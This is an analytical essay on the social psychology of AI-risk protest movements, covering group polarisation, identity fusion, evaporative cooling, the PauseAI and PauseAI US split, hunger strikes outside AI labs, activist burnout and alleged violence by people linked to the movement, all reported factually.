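People who repeat a respected forecaster's views are usually trying to find out what is true. But members of a group also want each other's respect, and in a group devoted to a cause, an easy way to earn it is to show more devotion than others do. The group can then become more extreme even if nobody has new evidence and no leader has asked for it. It can also become more extreme simply because its milder members leave.

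### Talking with people who agree

Group polarisation is the tendency of like-minded people to hold more extreme views after discussion than before. In 2005 David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie recruited 63 people from mostly liberal Boulder, Colorado, and mostly conservative Colorado Springs. They screened out people whose politics did not match their city's and formed ten small groups, each from a single city.

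Everyone first privately rated three proposals on a scale from 1 to 10. The proposals concerned an international treaty on global warming, affirmative action, and civil unions for same-sex couples. Each group then discussed the proposals one at a time, for about fifteen minutes each, and tried to agree on an answer. Afterwards everyone privately rated the proposals again.

*What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007) reports that, on average, people from Boulder became more liberal on all three issues and people from Colorado Springs became more conservative. The biggest shift was over the climate treaty, where the Colorado Springs average fell from about 5, near the middle of the scale, to about 3. Views within each group also became more alike. The second ratings were anonymous, so people were probably not just writing what their group wanted to hear.

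Psychologists usually give two explanations for why like-minded groups become more extreme. First, people who lean one way know more arguments for that side, so each of them hears new ones when they talk. Second, they compare themselves with each other. A woman who thinks of herself as unusually worried about AI may discover at a meeting that she is only average there, and raise her estimate of the danger to keep her standing. If several people do this, the average rises, and they have to raise their estimates again to stay above it.

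The study was small, lasted a few hours, and doesn't show whether the new opinions persisted. The mix of people probably matters a lot. In the political scientist James Fishkin's "deliberative polls", people with varied views get balanced briefings and a moderator, and they do not consistently polarise. A PauseAI meeting is more like the Boulder groups, because people join out of worry about AI. But if half of a chapter's recruits came because of other grievances, as the PauseAI Australia director estimated, its members may disagree about extinction more than an outsider would expect.

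### Feeling at one with the group

Some people experience identity fusion, in which they feel so at one with a group that an attack on it feels like an attack on themselves. William Swann, Ángel Gómez and colleagues, who developed the idea, measured it by asking people to choose from five pictures of a small circle for the person and a large circle for the group. The circles are apart in the first picture, and the small one is entirely inside the large one in the last. Anyone who picks the last picture counts as fused. In a later questionnaire, people instead rate seven statements, such as "I am one with my group".

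In experiments published in 2010, Swann and colleagues gave Spaniards versions of the trolley problem, a thought experiment about sacrificing one life to save several. Participants who were fused with Spain were much more willing than others to say they would jump in front of a runaway trolley to save fellow Spaniards. In another version, a Spaniard was about to jump to his death to kill several terrorists, and fused participants tended to say they would push him aside and jump instead. Spain would have gained nothing from the swap, since one Spaniard and the same terrorists would die either way. Fused participants may have wanted to spare the other man, or to be the one who gave the most.

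Rejection may not drive away people whose identity is fused with a group. In 2011 Gómez and colleagues reported that when such people believed their group had permanently excluded them, they became more willing to endorse extreme action on its behalf.

Evidence from people who have risked their lives is rarer. In 2014 Harvey Whitehouse, Swann and colleagues published a survey of 179 Libyan revolutionaries, nearly all of whom felt fused with their battalion. When they had to choose the group they were most fused with, 45% of front-line fighters chose the battalion over their family, compared with 28% of those in supporting roles. Fighting together may have created the bond, or the most closely bonded men may have gone to the front.

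Most of the research relies on what people say they would do, and respondents risk nothing by saying in a questionnaire that they would die for their group. One of the seven statements is that the person would do more for the group than any other member would, so high scorers can be expected to say they would make sacrifices in hypothetical situations too. The pictures avoid this overlap. Some critics also doubt that fusion is very different from identifying strongly with a group. Nobody seems to have measured fusion among AI campaigners. If some are fused, what they do will depend on what their group admires, which could be handing out leaflets every weekend.

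### Why a group might make membership costly

The economist Laurence Iannaccone explained in the early 1990s why churches that ask a lot of their members can outlast easygoing ones. A congregation, like a campaign, is worth more to each member when the others work hard for it. Half-hearted members contribute little but still enjoy what the keen ones produce. Leaders can't easily measure enthusiasm, but they can demand a sacrifice that only enthusiasts will accept, such as giving up alcohol or wearing odd clothes.

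Suppose a group has five keen members who each give it 10 hours a month and five half-hearted members who each give 2, an average of 6. Each hour of average effort is worth £10 a month to a keen member and £2 to a half-hearted one, so membership is worth £60 to a keen member and £12 to a half-hearted one. The group now demands a pointless sacrifice that costs everyone the equivalent of £35 a month. The half-hearted members leave, because £35 is more than membership is worth to them. The average rises to 10 hours, and each keen member gets £100 − £35 = £65, which is £5 more than before.

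If the sacrifice cost £45, they would be £5 worse off than at the start, so a group can easily demand too much. The example also leaves out the loss of half the members, which would matter a great deal to a campaign that depends on numbers. Iannaccone also pointed out that when a group's demands make members look strange to outsiders, life outside the group becomes less rewarding. Members then put more of their time into the group, which makes it harder to leave.

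It is less clear that the argument applies to secular groups. In 2003 Richard Sosis and Eric Bressler compared 83 American communes, mostly from the nineteenth century. They found that religious communes that demanded more sacrifice tended to last longer, but found no such pattern among secular ones. Demands for sacrifice can also select people who have less to lose rather than people who are more committed. An arrest may end a surgeon's career or a migrant's right to stay, but someone with no job or visa at stake risks much less.

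PauseAI asks little of most supporters, which fits its published values. These include "Anyone can contribute", and the group encourages social gatherings so that people make friends and feel at home. Stop AI's blockades do screen out less committed people, though their purpose is to get attention. When Fournes asked people to drop everything in September 2026, he asked a lot of them, but the request did not threaten the standing of anyone who kept working normally.

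### Habryka's account of competitive devotion

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, has combined several of these ideas to explain why some groups around effective altruism and the rationalist community did such harm. He was thinking mainly of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, a prominent effective altruist, went to prison for fraud, but also of Leverage Research and the Zizians.

Habryka thinks people who do extreme things mostly want to fit in, which is also why most people are conventional. In his account, a fairly normal group forms around a demanding standard, such as helping as many people as possible, and members who appear to live up to it gain respect. This does little harm while members feel secure. But if they fear for their place or compete for something scarce, each has a reason to display more devotion, often by making real personal sacrifices. People who dislike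 the rising standard leave, which raises it further for those who remain.

Members don't have to think the standard is sensible. Each tries to do what the others will approve of and can only guess what that is, so an act that looks devoted earns credit even if it does nothing for the cause. Someone who privately thinks the act is foolish sees only that nobody objects. Habryka therefore doubts that clever members are enough to protect a group. The result depends on the standard. Monks who try to outdo each other may end up meditating all day, which mainly harms themselves, while people who admire action on a world scale could end up committing fraud or terrorism.

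This was his leading guess about the cases he was considering, but he gave it no more than a 50% chance of being right and added, "I might also be really confused about the whole topic."

There are good reasons for that doubt. Habryka starts from groups that went wrong, so his cases can't show how many groups with insecure members and a demanding standard stayed healthy, as Benton House did. He cites as support that Yudkowsky described something similar more than ten years earlier, before there were many such cases to explain. But Yudkowsky's essay drew on *When Prophecy Fails*, whose central story is now in serious doubt. Habryka also predicts that the most insecure members will go furthest, but insecurity is easy to find in someone's past once they have done something terrible.

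A commenter proposed instead that effective altruism contains many ingredients of a cult, and that a small company or shared house can add the missing ones, a domineering leader and pressure to conform. Habryka replied that such checklists explain little, since academia also has rituals and jargon. The commenter then asked why so much more of the trouble had occurred among Bay Area rationalists than in, say, a Belgian university's effective altruism club. Habryka answered that FTX, the case he cared about most, was not in the Bay Area. But his own theory can explain much of the difference, because students with other friends and plans have less to fear from losing the club's approval.

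### When the moderates leave

Evaporative cooling, the last step in Habryka's account, can make a group more extreme without any competition. The name comes from the way a liquid cools as its fastest molecules escape. Suppose ten members have commitment scores of 1 to 10, and anyone more than 2 points below the average leaves. The members scoring 1, 2 and 3 leave first, which raises the average from 5.5 to 7. The member scoring 4 then leaves, followed by the member scoring 5, and the average settles at 8 even though nobody's commitment has changed.

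| | Scores of members | Average | Who leaves next |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 to 10 | 5.5 | 1, 2 and 3 |
| After the first departures | 4 to 10 | 7 | 4 |
| After the second | 5 to 10 | 7.5 | 5 |
| After the third | 6 to 10 | 8 | nobody |

The average has risen from 5.5 to 8, though nobody has changed their mind. The member who scored 5 was close to the average at first and is now an outlier.

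The result depends heavily on how much difference people will put up with. If they leave only when they are more than 4 points below the average, the group loses one member and the average rises to 6. If they leave only when they are more than 5 points below it, nobody leaves.

Departures can also make a group milder. If the members who score 9 and 10 leave the original ten to start their own group, the average among those who remain falls to 4.5, while the new group's average is 9.5. Something like this probably happened when PauseAI refused to break the law and the future founders of Stop AI had to go elsewhere. Stop AI later expelled one of those founders, which may have lowered its average a little.

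Evaporative cooling and group polarisation are hard to tell apart from outside the group. A survey showing that average commitment rose over a year would fit both. Distinguishing them would require following the same people over time, including those who left.

### The break between PauseAI and PauseAI US

PauseAI and PauseAI US are easy to confuse. In *Best way to start a local group*, a volunteer who had already helped PauseAI describes applying to start a chapter and realising only later that the application had gone to PauseAI US. In their mid-2026 funding appeal, da Rui and Fournes noted that PauseAI US was a separate organisation with a "different leadership team and approach". Some readers found that inadequate and wanted to know what PauseAI thought of the American group's conduct.

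PauseAI's chief executive answered them later in the year in an email to supporters, which stated that PauseAI "officially disendorses current PauseAI US leadership". The email explained that PauseAI would point out harmful actions but condemned attacks on people's character as incompatible with its commitment to nonviolence. It also made the practical argument that the movement would not win by vilifying people it was trying to bring to the table. PauseAI believed the AI safety community was starting to change its mind and would support a pause if campaigners made it easy to do so. PauseAI's *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause* likewise condemned the attacks on OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and his home, and asked members to act in good faith.

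Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, publicly judges people by name. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic although he thought companies like it were building something with a significant chance of destroying humanity's future. *The Moral Critic of the AI Industry* reports that Elmore called him a "sellout" and his long explanation "grade A cope". She has also written that it is wrong to defend the AI companies or have friends with a stake in what they are doing.

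Some of the complaints about Elmore came from her own side. One AI safety advocate wrote that she had harassed and psychologised him and compared him to a defender of slavery. They had quarrelled over his post about AI companies, which he says was a joke. Another commenter who had read the exchange hadn't taken it as a joke either, and thought Elmore's reading was the most natural one. A supporter in Britain had hesitated to join PauseAI's UK branch, assuming that the whole organisation endorsed her approach. Yudkowsky wrote that in PauseAI's position he would be "frantic to sever ties" and would probably change its name to do so, though he did not endorse every reason in the email.

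Elmore had defended her approach before the break, when Shapira interviewed her on his podcast, *Doom Debates*, in the episode *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*. She argued that the industry depends on people giving it the benefit of the doubt. She said that if she politely asks someone whether they have considered the harm they may do, they recite a practised justification, but a remark that hurts might make a decent person examine themselves. She also thinks audiences need to hear about an influential person's likely motives, even though the person will never admit to them. She calls refusing to discuss such motives "toxic charity".

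Shapira belongs to PauseAI US and shares most of Elmore's views, but he objected to part of this. He thinks it is fair to tell someone that taking a job at an AI company is wrong, but not to announce that they took it out of insecurity, because nobody else knows their motive and people who resent the diagnosis may ignore the moral argument. That seems right, but her method has had at least one success. *The Moral Critic of the AI Industry* describes an initial sympathy with Carlsmith and, in light of Elmore's response, asks whether it was too forgiving.

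Even people who disliked Elmore's manner criticised the principle in PauseAI's email. They pointed out that actions are among the best evidence of character, and that a movement to restrain powerful companies has to decide whose promises to believe. One critic called it absurd to treat an attack on someone's character as a kind of violence, because people can't cooperate ethically without judging whom to trust. Another thought Elmore's fault was misjudging people's characters. In this critic's view, the remedy was to describe people accurately, just as an activist who exaggerated the dangers of AI should describe those dangers accurately.

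A more workable proposal was for organisations to publish facts anyone can check, such as a company abandoning a safety commitment, and leave judgments of character to individuals. Many members repeat what their organisation says, and an organisation cannot know what is in someone's mind.

The dispute also concerned Elmore's call for "Nuremberg trials" of AI company employees, apparently including those who work on safety. Some commenters took this as a wish for state violence, since the original tribunal executed people for acts that no statute had defined as crimes at the time. Others replied that civilised societies use fair trials instead of violence. A practical objection was that safety researchers at the companies could supply evidence to help campaigners persuade politicians, but are less likely to do so for people who want to put them on trial.

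### Rivalry or strategy

Several of Elmore's targets take the danger at least as seriously as she does. She told Shapira that her p(doom) was probably 50 to 60%. She criticised the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, whose figure Shapira gave as about 70%, for being too fond of Anthropic and its models. She had also fallen out with Yudkowsky, who is more pessimistic still. By her account, he disliked her calling out company employees and said he was afraid of what she would do with power in his movement. If discussion among like-minded people had only made PauseAI US more worried than everyone else, the group would probably not target people like these.

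Elmore told Shapira that a high p(doom) is "really not enough", because the heads of the AI companies have had one too. She judges people by how they behave towards those companies, including their friendships and their enthusiasm for a chatbot. This part of the case fits Habryka's account best. Where nearly everyone believes in the danger, believing in it earns no credit, so people can stand out only by what they give up or whom they condemn. After the break, Shapira wrote in praise of Elmore that when she takes things further, it creates space for him and everyone else to advance in the same direction faster, which is also how a group's standard rises.

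PauseAI was short of funds, and Elmore was trying to raise $1 million. In Habryka's account, scarce money makes such competition worse. One commenter suspected that PauseAI had written its email partly to avoid upsetting large funders, who were angry with it in part because of PauseAI US. If so, PauseAI was also competing for approval, by showing that it was moderate.

Other parts of the case fit this explanation badly, because displays of devotion are supposed to win approval from the group a person wants to belong to, and Elmore lost much of that approval. In *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, she describes ten years as a leader in effective altruism, which had become a kind of extended family, and says the movement forced her to choose between it and doing the right thing. She may have gained standing elsewhere, and one commenter on the post thought her antagonistic tone attracted disillusioned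 effective altruists. But outsiders can't know whether she wanted that, and claiming she did would be the kind of public psychoanalysis that Shapira objected to.

The evidence for evaporative cooling is also mixed. Shapira remained a member in good standing after Elmore criticised him on his own show, and she describes PauseAI as a coalition of all kinds of people who think a pause would be good. Yet when a reader of *Thoughts on my relationship to EA* told Elmore that her tone was driving away potential supporters, she replied that PauseAI didn't need people like him. Another commenter pointed out that the reader had worked on a project arguing for the same outreach to Congress that her group does. A group that keeps losing people like him will become more combative even if the remaining members don't change.

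The break may lead American supporters who prefer a gentler approach to move to PauseAI and those who want more confrontation to choose PauseAI US. The two groups would then grow further apart without anyone changing their mind. There seem to be no membership figures showing whether this is happening.

Much of the dispute would exist even if nobody in either group cared about standing. Da Rui and Fournes borrow from Bill Moyer, a strategist of social movements, the idea that a movement needs ordinary citizens, reformers inside institutions, rebels, and "change agents" who organise the public. They class PauseAI as a change agent and fear it would lose credibility if people saw it as a rebel. It therefore has good reason to be polite to people whose support it hopes to win. Elmore thinks people who work for AI companies, or depend on them for access, are the hardest to persuade, and that voters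 and legislators matter more. On its donation page, *PauseAI US*, her organisation predicts that most of its good effects will come from moving the "Overton window", the range of policies that people consider acceptable.

These strategies could even help each other. In experiments published in 2022, Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg found that radical tactics by one group can increase support for a more moderate group in the same movement, apparently because the moderates look reasonable by comparison. But the public has to be able to tell the groups apart, which is difficult when both are called PauseAI. One commenter suggested that a funder offer Elmore a deal in which she would give the PauseAI US name to the international organisation and start her own group under a more polemical name.

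## Costly protest, distress and burnout

Few people who fear AI will ever go to jail or go on hunger strike to stop it, and some who do may be no more afraid than those who don't. The best evidence on who takes such steps comes from the American civil rights movement.

### Who goes through with it

For the 1964 Freedom Summer project, civil rights groups brought volunteers, mostly white students from the North, to Mississippi to register Black voters and teach in "freedom schools". As the project began, Ku Klux Klan members murdered three of its workers, including a volunteer who had just arrived.

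The sociologist Doug McAdam found the original application forms and compared the people who went with those who were accepted but withdrew. *Recruitment to High-Risk Activism* (1986) covers 720 participants and 239 people who withdrew, about a quarter of those accepted. In their applications, the two groups supported the project's aims equally strongly. But the participants belonged to more organisations, had done more civil rights work before and had more close ties to other people who were going. McAdam could check these ties because the form asked applicants whom they wanted to keep informed about their summer.

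The applicants filled in these forms before anyone knew who would go, so they could not adjust their stated motives to fit what they later did. The comparison doesn't prove that friendships led students to go, since people with activist friends may differ in other ways, and some students withdrew because their parents objected. But it suggests that beyond a certain point, stronger belief doesn't explain who acts. A friend who is also going can make a frightening step easier to take and embarrassing to back out of.

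The available evidence on costly protest against AI fits this pattern. Wynd Kaufmyn, the retired teacher who went to jail, met Stop AI's founders at a pro-Palestinian protest and began going to their meetings. Before Guido Reichstadter campaigned against AI, he spent 28 hours on top of a bridge in Washington to protest the Supreme Court's abortion ruling, Morgan reports. Phoebe Thomas Sorgen, a 71-year-old activist, met him at a demonstration about immigration. About three months later, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London*, she was worried about AI and considering a hunger strike herself. But all three acted or were close to acting, and nobody has compared them with campaigners who considered the same step and decided against it.

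McAdam also traced some of the applicants about twenty years later. *The Biographical Consequences of Activism* (1989) compares 212 participants with 118 people who had withdrawn. The participants were still more politically active, but they had lower incomes and were less likely to be married. Because both groups had once wanted to go, this is better evidence of lasting effects than a comparison with the general public. It isn't conclusive, since the participants were more active to begin with. Some people may also gladly accept a lower income for a life in politics or teaching.

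### The hunger strikes

On 1 September 2025, Reichstadter put a folding chair and a chalkboard outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters and stopped eating. He gave a security guard a letter asking to meet the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and told The San Francisco Standard that he would fast until Amodei agreed. Anthropic did not respond publicly, and he ended his fast after 30 days.

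Michaël Trazzi, then 29 and a former AI safety researcher, began a fast outside Google DeepMind's London offices on 5 September in support of Reichstadter. He asked DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, for the same conditional promise to pause that his marches later demanded of every major company. Trazzi told Waite (2025), in *Meet the protesters staging a hunger strike to prevent AI ‘catastrophe’*, that he chose this demand partly because Hassabis might agree to it within a couple of weeks. On his fourth day he got tired climbing stairs but felt "energised by the support". Denys Sheremet, who had dropped out of a master's degree in AI before finishing his thesis, travelled from Amsterdam to join him. After about a week Trazzi fainted, and he stopped on the advice of two doctors. Sheremet continued after that but also stopped before Reichstadter did.

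Elliot Callender, who is 22, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic on 23 November 2026. *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) reports that he was still fasting on 2 December, his tenth day. He had protested against both Anthropic and OpenAI in the preceding months. TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) lists eight conditions, any one of which would end his fast. One is that Anthropic put a warning headed "AI might kill everyone" on all its products. Another is that it halt all its AI development and spend at least 80% of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty. Callender would also stop if he found a better use for his time or if his health fell below limits he had set himself.

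A second protester, Sky Parker, joined him for a planned four days. *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* (Davis, 2026) reports that several others sat with him around a table of empty plates on Thanksgiving. Anthropic did not immediately reply to Davis's request for comment.

Even people who fear AI disagree about whether the fasts did any good. In the Effective Altruism Forum thread *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic by one guy concerned*, one commenter thought Reichstadter's fast looked more like self-harm than legitimate protest. He argued that it could not force Anthropic to do anything and would mostly impress people who already agreed. He also suspected that it served to show loyalty to other radicals, and he reported the thread to the moderators because attention might encourage imitators. Another commenter replied that effective altruists dismiss such tactics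 too quickly. This commenter, who had reviewed research on large non-violent protests, was about 90% confident that such protests work but very uncertain about hunger strikes. Trazzi later made a 22-minute documentary about the London strike, *The hunger strike to stop the AI race*, and says that DeepMind employees supported it internally.

Outsiders can't know whether someone is fasting to show loyalty, but it is easier to check whether one fast leads to others. Reichstadter inspired Trazzi to fast, and Sheremet joined Trazzi. Asked whether more people might put their bodies or freedom at risk, Trazzi told Waite, "That's the goal." A person can accept a risk to their own health, but people who imitate them may be less healthy, less experienced or more reluctant to stop. For example, Reichstadter had previously fasted for two weeks, but someone copying his 30-day fast might never have fasted.

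### How doctors judge whether a fast is voluntary

Most guidance for doctors on hunger strikes concerns prisoners. The main document is the World Medical Association's *Declaration of Malta on Hunger Strikers* (1991, last revised in 2017). It starts from the observation that hunger strikers rarely want to die, though some are prepared to.

Under the declaration, a doctor must first establish that the person can make the decision. *Redesigning Prison Healthcare* divides this ability into understanding the relevant information, retaining it, weighing it and communicating a choice. A psychiatric diagnosis alone doesn't show that someone lacks this ability. A belief that AI will probably kill everyone doesn't show it either, because a person can believe that and still understand what fasting does to the body. The doctor should explain the dangers in plain language and ask what the person has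 understood.

The doctor must also find out whether the choice is the person's own. They must have this conversation in private, because family and fellow protesters can apply pressure as well as the authorities. According to the declaration, a decision made under threats, peer pressure or coercion has no moral force. But the doctor may not put undue pressure on the person to start eating, and must never force-feed someone who is competent and refuses food.

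Doctors should ask hunger strikers every day whether they want to continue, partly because fasting can damage their judgement. *Providing health care in politically charged contexts* (Haselwarter, Wild and Kuehlmeyer, 2021) notes that a person of normal weight survives for two to three months on average with fluids but no food. Confusion, memory loss and delusions can set in before that, so someone who thought carefully before starting a fast may be unable to reconsider it properly by the fortieth day. Starting to eat again can also be fatal without medical care.

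Unlike prisoners, people on hunger strike in public can go home whenever they like and choose their own doctor. But Haselwarter and colleagues think group pressure is a greater risk when a group strikes in public, because supporters and other strikers are always there. In the case they studied, about 50 asylum seekers on hunger strike camped in a German square. On the fourth day they announced that they would also stop drinking, which can kill within about a week. The police cleared the camp on the eighth day, and nobody died.

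*Between Sympathy, Fascination, and Powerlessness* (Vanobberghen, Lafaut and colleagues, 2022) describes such pressure during a hunger strike. In 2014, 45 undocumented migrants in Brussels lived on sweetened drinks for 64 days to demand residence permits. Their spokesman opposed taking vitamins because he thought they contained a lot of calories and the strikers might face accusations of cheating. A doctor persuaded a few people that the pills would prevent pain, and then everyone agreed to take them. The volunteers caring for the group feared that if one person stopped drinking, the rest might follow to avoid losing face. Forty men slept in one room, so no consultation was private, and the volunteers later recommended a separate room for future strikes. Some volunteers had nightmares or cried without knowing why.

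Nothing in the press reports suggests that anyone coerced the people who fasted over AI. In a video call that a reporter watched, Reichstadter gave Sheremet advice on nutrition and encouraged him to stay strong, and Sheremet told him to "keep it up". This is ordinary solidarity, and the advice may have made the fast safer. But under the declaration, a doctor would still want to ask each man, alone, whether he could stop the next day without feeling that he had let the other down. Trazzi stopped when doctors told him to. He thanked his supporters, said that the movement would continue, and went on to organise its marches, so he apparently kept his place in it.

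Callender's list of conditions is a sensible precaution because he decided in advance, while he could still think clearly, that failing health would end the fast. But he chose the limits himself, and unless somebody else checks them, he will have to judge whether he has reached them just when his judgement is least reliable. According to *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ* (Ferreira, 2026), he has also said that he could go on for more than 40 days, which would be bad press for Anthropic. Saying so publicly may increase the pressure on the company, but it also makes it harder for him to stop on day fifteen without seeming to have failed. Parker's four-day limit avoids this problem, though a fast that is certain to end soon puts little pressure on anyone.

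### Why activists burn out

Ordinary work will exhaust many more campaigners than fasting will. Burnout is lasting exhaustion, cynicism and loss of effectiveness caused by prolonged strain. The psychiatrist Robert Coles, who worked with young civil rights campaigners in the South, saw something like it before the word was in use. His *Social Struggle and Weariness* (1964) describes how people who had faced jail and violence with great courage became exhausted, despairing and full of rage.

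Cher Weixia Chen and Paul Gorski interviewed 22 American activists who had burned out for *Burnout in Social Justice and Human Rights Activists* (2015). The activists described failing health, anxiety and loss of hope, and some had given up activism. They traced this partly to the emotional weight of knowing about so much suffering and feeling responsible for it. They also blamed their movements for what Chen and Gorski call a culture of martyrdom, in which colleagues expected them to be selfless and treated rest, or even talk of being tired, as self-indulgence. Someone who took a weekend off could feel they had betrayed the people they were meant to be helping.

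Conflict between activists was another cause. It came up again in *"Nobody's Paying Me to Cry"* (2019), for which Gorski and two other colleagues interviewed 17 animal rights activists. Those activists are a close comparison for people who fear human extinction, because they too believe that an enormous catastrophe is under way and that most people ignore it.

All of these interviewees had burned out, so their accounts can't show how common burnout is, or whether activists who stayed well worked in gentler movements or coped better with the same one. The interviews do identify conditions to look for, and several are present in AI safety activism. Its members feel responsible for everyone alive, they have quarrelled bitterly with former allies, and expected-value calculations can make it seem that people will die if they take an evening off.

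Working to exhaustion is also usually a poor strategy. Suppose one campaigner works 70 hours a week and burns out after nine months (39 weeks), while another works 40 hours a week and carries on. The first works 2,730 hours in total. The second reaches that total after about sixteen months and 6,240 hours after three years. But if the campaign is decided within a year, the second will have worked at most 2,080 hours by then, fewer than the first. Activists with very short timelines can therefore use this calculation to defend overwork, but it leaves out the harm to the person and the mistakes that exhausted people make, and it depends on the timelines being right.

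Colleagues may see that someone is struggling without knowing how to help. Kaufmyn told Morgan that she could tell Sam Kirchner, one of Stop AI's founders, was "really depressed" and that she wanted to help him, but he was always guarded. Others who knew him said he had become consumed by the thought that AI might hurt his sister. These accounts are friends' impressions, not a diagnosis, and were given after he disappeared, when people tend to look back for warning signs. Stop AI has since asked members of Extinction Rebellion for advice on mutual care.

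### Distress about climate change and about AI

Fear for humanity's future is common among people who have never joined a campaign. In a 2021 survey of 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries, Caroline Hickman and colleagues found that 59% were very or extremely worried about climate change, and more than 45% said their feelings about it harmed their daily lives. More than half (56%) agreed that "humanity is doomed", and 39% were hesitant to have children. Young people who thought their government was failing or betraying them tended to be more distressed.

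Avaaz, a campaigning organisation, paid for the survey. It is also easy to agree with a bleak sentence in a questionnaire, and many of those who did were presumably studying, working and going out with friends. Even so, believing that humanity is doomed is evidently not unusual, and people can come to believe it without a high-demand group. The link with betrayal may matter for AI too. Reichstadter complained to The San Francisco Standard that Anthropic was building something its own chief executive admitted could kill Reichstadter's children.

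There is much less data on distress about AI. In the American Psychological Association's *Stress in America* survey for 2025, 57% of US adults called the rise of AI a significant source of stress, up from 49% a year earlier. But this figure does not separate people worried about losing a job from people worried about extinction. There also seems to be no published survey of mental health among people who work on AI safety, so it is unclear whether they are more distressed than climate scientists or nurses, for example.

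### Whether activism is good for people

Activism may protect some people from this distress. For *Some Benefits of Being an Activist* (2009), Malte Klar and Tim Kasser surveyed 344 American college students and then 718 other adults, made up of activists and a matched comparison group. In both surveys, people who were more committed to activism tended to report greater wellbeing. This was mainly true of conventional activism, such as writing letters and going to meetings. Willingness to take serious risks, such as arrest, had little connection with wellbeing.

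Research on climate anxiety suggests the same, though less clearly. Sarah Schwartz and colleagues (2022) surveyed 284 American students in *Climate Change Anxiety and Mental Health*. Students whose worry about the climate interfered with their thinking and sleep tended to have more symptoms of depression, but this link was weaker among those who took part in collective action. It was no weaker among those who acted alone, for example by recycling. Collective action did not weaken the link with general anxiety, so it may reduce hopelessness but not fear.

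These surveys questioned people only once, so they can't show whether activism made anyone feel better. People who are already energetic and hopeful may be more likely to join, and people who feel bad may leave. Suppose 100 people join a campaign, 40 of them are distressed, and campaigning has no effect on anyone's mood. If half of the distressed members quit within a year, 20 of the remaining 80 members, or 25%, are distressed. If 40% of similar people who never joined are distressed, a survey comparing the two groups will make campaigning look very good for people. Conversely, if the most frightened people are the most likely to join, a campaign that helps them may look as though it had frightened them.

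Klar and Kasser's third study avoided this problem by randomly assigning 296 students to three groups. One group wrote to the director of their college cafeteria about ethical questions such as where the food came from, another wrote about matters such as its taste, and the third wrote nothing. Overall wellbeing hardly differed between the groups, but the students who had written about ethics felt more alive and energetic than those who had written about taste. This is evidence that activism can lift someone's mood, but the effect was limited to one measure, and writing a letter about food is very different from campaigning to prevent extinction.

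Parissa Ballard, Lindsay Hoyt and Mark Pachucki (2019) used a national American study that followed 9,471 young people over several years, and matched those who took part in civic life with similar people who did not. Those who voted or volunteered had somewhat better mental health later. Activism was not linked to better or worse mental health, though activists went on to have higher incomes and took more risks with their health. McAdam's Freedom Summer volunteers, in contrast, earned less than the people who had stayed at home. Findings about students who go on an occasional march may not apply to activists who spend a summer facing arrest and violence.

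## From protest to threats and violence

Fasts and blockades mainly endanger their participants. But two men connected with the movement, one of them only loosely, are accused of violence against others. Neither is known to have been convicted over these allegations.

### Sam Kirchner

Sam Kirchner had a background in engineering and delivered food for DoorDash before he helped found Stop AI. Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric* reports that he moved from Seattle to San Francisco and spent four months in a homeless shelter. He often said he was committed to nonviolence, and friends say they believed him.

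By the autumn of 2025 Kirchner was losing influence in the group. On 28 October members elected Matthew Hall as leader. Hall and others wanted a more hopeful message than Kirchner did, and Hall thinks this made Kirchner feel "betrayed and scared". Kirchner was also facing trial for blocking OpenAI's doors.

Reporters could not reach Kirchner, so this account comes mainly from Hall and Wynd Kaufmyn. They say that at a planning meeting on Sunday 16 November he argued with the others about the wording for a demonstration, then left, saying he would go ahead alone. That evening he allegedly demanded access to the group's money and punched Hall several times in the head when Hall refused. Hall went to hospital and later showed a reporter his discharge form. By Hall's account, Kirchner apologised the next day but said, "The nonviolence ship has sailed for me."

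Members called the police, but nothing came of it, and for a few days they dealt with the matter privately. They kept Kirchner away from the money and expelled him. Before dawn on Friday 21 November he posted that he was no longer part of Stop AI, and later that day he missed a court hearing. Members found his home unlocked and his laptop and phone inside, but he was gone. They warned the police and the major AI companies. OpenAI told its San Francisco staff to stay indoors and to remove their badges when they left.

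The extent of the danger is unclear. Goldman reports that callers told police Kirchner had threatened to go to several OpenAI offices and "murder people", and police said over the radio that he might have bought weapons. Stop AI said it knew of no specific threat and had not believed he had a weapon. A senior member of OpenAI's security team wrote that day that there was no sign of an active threat.

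A judge issued a warrant for Kirchner's arrest because he missed the hearing. His disappearance was still unexplained in July 2026, according to קאהאן's *מוביל בתנועת ההתנגדות ל-AI נעלם והפעילים מתכוננים למלחמה* (2026). At a press conference, Kaufmyn turned to a livestream camera and pleaded with Kirchner to get in touch, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*. Nobody seems to have charged him over the alleged assault or publicly linked him to any attack on the AI industry.

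Stop AI reported its co-founder, Kirchner, to the police and said so publicly. Even a commentator in City Journal, who thought the movement had given Kirchner a moral rationale for violence, credited the group for this. Stop AI has been less clear about its other founder, Guido Reichstadter. According to Duffy's *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly*, the group's leaders say that he, like Kirchner, was removed after "provocative statements regarding violence". But Gazetteer SF still described Reichstadter as affiliated with Stop AI when it covered the trial.

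### Daniel Moreno-Gama

On 10 April 2026, someone threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. It set a gate on fire but hurt nobody. Within hours, police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters, where he had allegedly threatened to burn down the building. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), he had come to kill Altman. He allegedly carried a document that called for killing AI executives and asked others to join him.

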